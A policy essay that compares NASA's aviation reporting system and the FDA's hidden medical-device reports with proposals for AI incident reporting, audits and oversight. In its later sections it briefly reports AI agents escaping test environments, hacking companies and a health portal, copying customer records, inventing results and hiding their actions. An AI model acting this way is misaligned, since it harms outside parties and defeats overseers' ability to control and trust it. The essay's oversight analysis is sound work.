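A pilot cannot use the system to hide a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. NASA leaves the names in both kinds of report.

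### What the alerts changed

The system received about 400 reports a month when it began. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual figure now at more than 10,000 a month and the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million. AINonline (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

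Some replies to alerts show a direct effect. After NASA warned Los Angeles airport in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. In response to another alert that year, the FAA found that a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different turn directions for a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. The FAA expected to correct the charts by October. A third alert concerned a problem that Charlotte airport already knew about.

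NASA picked these examples itself, and they more often describe changes officials promised than changes they completed. They are still better evidence than the total of 8,150 alerts, which doesn't show how many led to a change.

NASA also credits the system with a part in larger reforms. One is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical stages of a flight. Another changed the title of the pilot who is not at the controls from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that this pilot has a job to do. Other people worked on these reforms too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

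### Why the number of reports is not a rate

Annual reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had risen again to 106,087 by 2023. The number of reports depends partly on how much people fly, so the 2020 drop does not mean that flying became 39% safer.

Even in a normal year, the number of reports depends on people's reasons for sending them. Pilots have a stronger reason to seek immunity by reporting a mistake if they think a controller noticed it. Several people may also report the same event. NASA combines their reports into one record, but warns database users that it does not verify the reports.

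The public database is even more selective. According to an older article by InvestigateWest, analysts fully processed only about 20% of reports, and the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997. Counts of the public entries therefore partly reflect which reports the analysts had time to process.

NASA says that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, although people sometimes treat them as one. The aviation safety reference work SKYbrary makes the same criticism in its entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. When reports to a similar programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation warned that employees might simply have taken part less, according to AINonline.

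NASA once tried to fill the gap by surveying pilots about safety incidents. A survey can in principle produce a rate because the researchers choose whom to ask. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) described a report that advised against using NASA's survey to measure rates or trends.

### The device reports that doctors could not see

MAUDE, a public FDA database, contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. Under alternative summary reporting, which began in 1997, a manufacturer could ask the FDA for permission to send periodic spreadsheets of well-known problems with a device instead of individual reports. The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE.

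The exemptions had a sensible purpose. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, said in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so similar that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could look for new problems and sudden increases. Kessler recalled that the agency at first published its list of exempt devices, which was short. By 2019 it would not give reporters a complete list of the roughly 100 devices.

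The investigation found that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents in this way since 2016. The clearest example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue. If it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. In 2016, the hidden files received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. MAUDE, which surgeons could see, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1% of the total.

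One such surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, was helping to remove an appendix when a stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Neither Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, nor an engineer who advised hospitals on which equipment to buy had ever heard of the summary reports. A consultant to device makers pointed out that sales representatives could show doctors the public reports and ignore the rest.

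The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) had already shown in 2018 that makers of breast implants had used summary reports to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of public view. Later FDA disclosures raised the number to more than 350,000. In May 2019, Abernethy and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, announced that the agency had ended summary reporting for breast implants and would soon end it for every device.

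In June, Shuren said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA had granted 108 reporting exemptions since 1997 and was revoking those of the last 13 manufacturers that still held them. The FDA also released the old files. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in them.

| Device | Incidents in the released files |
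|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

These numbers do not show that glucose meters are the most dangerous device on the list, because meters are used so often. About a tenth of Americans have diabetes, and most of them use a meter several times a day. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* warns that device reports cannot show how frequently problems occur, because people under-report and nobody knows how often each device is used. A change in the reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. Medtronic reported 1,000 problems with surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its reporting exemption.

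Shuren said the programme freed reviewers to look for new dangers, and that product labels often already described the known ones. That is a good argument for letting reviewers read a spreadsheet, but not for keeping it from surgeons. A surgeon can read on a label that a stapler may misfire and still not know that it happened thousands of times last year.

The FDA says it did not publish the spreadsheets because their format did not fit MAUDE. If so, millions of reports stayed hidden without anyone having to show that publishing them would reveal a trade secret or invade a patient's privacy. In 2017 the agency partly addressed the problem by requiring manufacturers to file a short companion report in MAUDE with the number of incidents in each spreadsheet.

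Publication also let outsiders check whether manufacturers had followed the rules. Summary reports were not supposed to include deaths, except for some linked to older heart valves. KFF Health News found 176 deaths in the files, 59 of which did not fit the exception. Only eight of the 59 seemed to have been revised in later summary reports. The FDA replied that it normally questioned manufacturers about such entries, and that the entries made up a tiny fraction of the total.

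The FDA had been receiving nonpublic summary reports on staplers for nearly 20 years, but publicity seems to have prompted it to act. It began a safety review soon after the first article appeared, and in October 2021 it placed staplers under stricter oversight.

The FDA still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device, but not of deaths or serious injuries. It now publishes these summaries. Patient advocates complain that a summary of 156 events still appears in MAUDE as a single report with a note attached, so a careless reader could undercount the events.

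### How much of this applies to AI

NASA publishes reports of aviation safety events without identifying the reporter. This protects the reporter's identity because thousands of pilots could have been flying the aircraft. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a description of an event often identifies the company.

Individual engineers who report problems would be easier to protect, since each developer employs many of them. But the FAA persuades pilots to report by promising not to suspend their licences, and AI engineers, who don't have licences, are more likely to fear being fired. They would need protection from their employer. The company would need a separate limit on how regulators could use the report, like the one Congress wrote for cyberattack reports.

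Wei and Heim have other doubts about copying aviation. AI companies compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI developers could let the industry capture its regulator.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system for railroads and hired the same independent operator, NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought the programme was ineffective. An independent recipient is evidently not enough to get companies to take part in a voluntary programme if they see little benefit in it.

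AI systems also change faster than airports or surgical staplers. A warning about a taxiway may be useful for years, but a warning about a faulty model may be outdated within months because the developer has replaced the model. Warnings about the systems around a model should stay useful for longer. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages, and other developers could learn from that flaw whichever model they were testing. They would need to hear about it quickly, because an attacker with current AI tools might need only hours to exploit a flaw, while NASA allows five working days just for the first reading of a report.

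AI developers could improve on aviation reporting because their agents leave logs, whereas NASA learns about most mistakes only if someone remembers them and chooses to report them. A developer could report how many hours its agents had run and how many times they had broken out of a test environment, and an agency could then calculate a rate. The rate would leave out incidents the developer hadn't detected, and detection can take months, as it did for some of the visa applications made by Anthropic's model.

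California's Office of Emergency Services, like NASA, receives reports but does not enforce the rules. However, it keeps the company's name and may pass the report to the attorney general, who enforces the AI law. NASA no longer has the names of pilots from old reports, so it could not give them to the FAA. An AI agency can't delete companies' names from mandatory reports in the same way, because it has to follow up with the developer and count each incident once. It would have to rely on a legal promise not to disclose the names, which is weaker protection than deleting them.

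NIST, the federal standards agency, might be a better candidate to run a voluntary system, because it has technical staff and cannot punish anyone. However, officials reportedly told its AI testing centre this year to stop publishing findings on frontier models. Similar orders could make a NIST system less useful, just as NASA's system would have done little for pilots if the White House had been able to keep its alerts secret.

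AI reporting could also follow the aviation rules in separating mandatory from voluntary reports. In the invented gateway case, the agent copied 1,200 customer records from another company. That resembles an accident because outsiders were harmed, so the developer should have to report it under its own name. If the monitor had stopped the agent at the gateway, the event would have been a near miss, and an engineer could have reported it in confidence. The recipient could then have warned the gateway's maker without revealing the source.

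A state could easily repeat the FDA's mistake. Surgeons found 84 stapler reports in MAUDE and had no reason to suspect that thousands were missing. They might have been more cautious if the database had contained no stapler reports and a note explaining why. California's annual report could mislead readers in the same way, because it need not cover the quarterly summaries on internal use or reports from the public that officials chose not to review. The office could follow the FDA's 2017 remedy and state how many of each it received, even if it published nothing else about them.

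## How outsiders can check records they cannot read

Suppose California's first annual report states that there were no critical safety incidents in 2026. Outsiders could not tell from the published zero alone whether that was true. It may be, given how narrowly the law defines these incidents. But a developer may also have had one and not reported it, or filed a report that nobody at the office opened. Or officials may have read the report and found a reason not to count the incident, because they wanted to help the company.

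A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that AI companies evaluate their own safety and decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

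Several kinds of people could check the records on the public's behalf, and they would find different failures.

| Who checks | Developer hid an incident | Agency neglected a report | Agency favoured a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Rarely | Yes, if it asks for the files | Yes, if it compares them |
| State auditor or inspector general | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Judge reading in private | No | No | Only in the disputed documents |
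| Accredited researcher | Sometimes, from odd gaps in the data | Yes | Yes, with enough cases |
| Incident investigator | Yes, for the incident in question | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Whistleblower | Yes, from inside the company | Yes, from inside the agency | Yes, from inside the agency |
| Anyone, once the records open | Rarely | Yes, years later | Yes, years later |

### Committees, auditors and judges

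SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the Legislature, so a committee could read them in a closed session and compare them with the annual report. PYMNTS describes a federal bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

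A committee that finds a problem may be unable to tell voters what it is. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not explain why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of phone records. A state committee could reduce this problem by agreeing with the office in advance on what the committee may publish, such as whether the annual report is accurate. It would also need staff who can tell a serious containment failure from a trivial one.

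The California State Auditor has a legal right to see state agencies' records, including confidential ones. The auditor could sample incident reports, repeat the office's review and check what the annual report left out. The published result might need only a sentence, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, has a useful model. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A similar statement from the auditor would tell readers of a very short annual report whether officials had cut anything important.

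Inspectors general do this work inside federal agencies, but they can't make an agency act on what they find. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, did not act on findings from its inspector general before its 2015 data breach. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate them. The White House has no inspector general, so nobody in that role can examine how the National Cyber Director's office helps run the federal testing framework.

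The judge in the Protect Democracy case could read all 60 disputed pages in private in an afternoon. A private reading would be of little use in checking California's incident reports, because SB 53 exempts each report as a whole and a judge would have little left to decide after confirming that a document is an incident report.

Some judges have also accepted a claim of secrecy without reading the document. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the trial judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report. It described an engine fire and safety modifications that the Air Force had failed to make, and contained almost nothing about the secret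 equipment. Even so, an appeals court declined to reopen the case.

### Auditors inside the companies

A government auditor who examines an agency's files won't find a report that a developer never wrote, so someone has to look inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine a developer's models, training processes and governance records, and interview its staff. A few of the auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

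Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels, according to how much auditors must take the company's word for. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. So even a good audit today can miss an incident that a company is determined to hide.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and a separate body would audit the auditors. These rules could be hard to apply in a field with so few experts. Dean Ball is listed among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, advised Singer and colleagues on their study of California's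 law, and now works at OpenAI.

Congress has two such proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would bring in audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes embedding independent reviewers in the companies right away, while a bipartisan commission works out the rest of the government's role.

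### Researchers and incident investigators

The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers work with confidential data in secure rooms. They swear to protect the data for life, can go to prison for disclosing it, and can't take out results until staff have checked them. An AI agency could do the same. A researcher might test whether officials had graded similar incidents at two companies differently, or whether one developer had reported far fewer incidents than expected given its use of AI agents.

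The main obstacle is again the small number of developers, which makes almost any statistic risky to publish. A researcher could still publish a judgement, such as "officials applied the definition consistently". The agency should not have sole choice of the researchers, because it could turn away its critics. SB 53 would probably also need an amendment, since its list of bodies that may receive reports does not include researchers.

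Investigators study one event in depth. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of AI incidents. The nearest American precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A bipartisan bill would now create a board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

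For now, investigators work on terms that the developer accepts. Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at one week's events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal for a full investigation. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

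Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, a problem crash investigators don't have. They also argue that science lacks reliable ways to minimise it. Investigators therefore can't rely on a model's explanation and should compare it with records the model could not alter.

### Whistleblowers and opening dates

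An employee may be the only person outside a company's management who knows that it decided not to report something. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. In the invented gateway case, an engineer who maintained the company's network might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or violation, but an escape that nobody is required to report may not be either.

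State employees can complain to the State Auditor about their own agency. This is probably the best way to discover favouritism, since an official who favours a company is unlikely to write down the reason. But a whistleblower can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a lack of complaints does not prove that an agency has acted properly. A tip is most useful for helping an auditor decide which files to open.

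A set date for opening records would let outsiders check them eventually without anyone taking a personal risk. The US government automatically declassifies most classified records after 25 years, with exceptions. SB 53 sets no date, and 25 years would be too long for AI incidents because the officials responsible would have retired and the models would be obsolete. A legislature could open incident narratives after, say, seven years and make the agency justify each exception. Officials would also have a reason to record their decisions properly if they expected outsiders to read the file eventually.

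Companies might write less if they knew when their records would be opened, particularly if people could still sue them then. Setting an opening date also conflicts with deleting records early to protect them from theft. The agency could erase the technical description of a flaw on schedule but keep the dates, the decision and the reasons for it.

### Incidents that never reach a record

None of these readers can assess how an agency handled an incident that no developer had to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, shows how much companies now decide for themselves about reporting incidents. After discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised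 for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Yet The Decoder notes that METR's May study of four developers documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped their test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

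GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, addresses this gap. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies they had breached. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
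3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish reliably whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reports of near misses would help officials notice when a developer reports unexpectedly little. If four developers each report dozens of near misses a year and a fifth reports none, the fifth either has unusually good controls or isn't looking for them. If developers reported only serious incidents, a count of zero would be unremarkable.

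Hugging Face contacted the FBI about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. If victims could tell whose agents had attacked them, an agency could also compare their reports with the developers' and see which developers had not reported an attack.

Investigators also need developers to preserve the evidence. SB 53 does not require developers to keep an agent's logs. A rule like GovAI's fifth recommendation could have required OpenAI to copy its agents' message board before a repair erased it. But developers would then have more sensitive logs to protect.

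GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to privately exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Few details of how they use the agreement are public, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning has ever reached the engineers who needed it. An agency could require confirmation that each developer had received a particular lesson without publishing the lesson.

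Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, think that reporting by frontier developers will never be enough. Their memo responds to New York's law, which covers models based on the resources used to train them. They would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Developers can't see what such a model does on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the model.

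Wider reporting would make totals safer to publish, because more companies would contribute to them. It would also bring in many minor reports, which a small office might struggle to read. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards yet exist for describing AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. Without a common form, officials might not be able to compare the reports. The memo also calls for cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

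### A published evaluation of Mythos Preview

The Institute for Law & AI argues that observing real incidents can settle political and factual disagreements about AI. But these observations can settle disagreements only for people who see the evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute has shown that an official body can publish a good deal about a named model, even on a subject as sensitive as hacking.

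*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, released in April 2026, reports the AI Security Institute's tests of a model that Anthropic had announced that month. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

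The evaluation also reports failures and limits. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the institute expected a higher limit to produce better results.

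The institute did not publish the attacks the model devised or transcripts of its attempts, so a criminal would learn that the model was dangerous but not how to repeat what it did. The post also omits the terms on which Anthropic provided the model, such as whether the company could review the findings before publication. Those terms would have been safe to disclose and would have helped readers judge how independent the evaluation was.

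Because the institute gave the number of attempts, readers can judge how uncertain the results are. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the network attack could be luck. The first success on the industrial simulation is better evidence of progress. The April findings were out of date within about a month, which supports Brundage and colleagues' advice that an assessment should state the conditions under which it stops being valid.

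This is a fairly easy case for publication, though, because high scores did not contradict Anthropic's own message that Mythos was too powerful for general release. Publishing a finding that the company's safeguards had failed would be a much harder test of the arrangement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers don't have to provide a model before release, disclose incidents or act when the institute's assessment differs from their own. If the institute has published nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it was too busy to test the model or the developer refused to provide it.

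### Figures about the agency's own work

The institute could resolve that doubt by publishing how many requests for access developers had refused. Agencies that hold confidential records could publish similar figures about what their own officials did, which need not describe any company. Freedom of information law provides a close precedent. It requires each federal agency to report every year how many requests it received and processed, how long it took and which exemptions it used.

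| Figure | Problem it could expose | How to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries received and reviewed | Unread files | Exact numbers |
| Reports from the public received and reviewed | Officials ignoring the public | Exact numbers |
| Developers' incident reports received and reviewed | A backlog | A range, and whether officials reviewed all of them |
| Median time to first review | Delay | One figure for all types of report |
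| Transfers to other bodies, by type of recipient | Too many reports going to prosecutors | Exact numbers, a year later |
| Requests for access refused, and why | Needless secrecy | Exact numbers |
| Breaches and unauthorised access | Poor security | Exact numbers, once the developers know |

Publishing even these numbers can reveal something about a company. If five large developers each filed an internal-use summary every quarter, the office would receive about 20 a year. If it then announced that developers had filed 21 documents of all kinds, readers could guess that one was an incident report. A published count of one transfer to the attorney general might warn a company that it was under investigation.

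The office can prevent most of this by choosing which figures to add together. It should not publish a grand total that includes incident reports, because readers could subtract the other figures from it. The year's delay makes a transfer less likely to alert a suspect, and the office could wait longer if an investigation was still open. The median review time needs less protection, because a reader who worked out that it came mainly from one developer's reports would learn only how long officials took to review them.

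Published counts can also mislead. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that approves American foreign intelligence surveillance refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of recent applications, which the published figures did not show. Similarly, a median review time of two days could mean that an office is efficient or that it barely reads the reports. The State Auditor could find out which by re-reviewing ten reports chosen at random.
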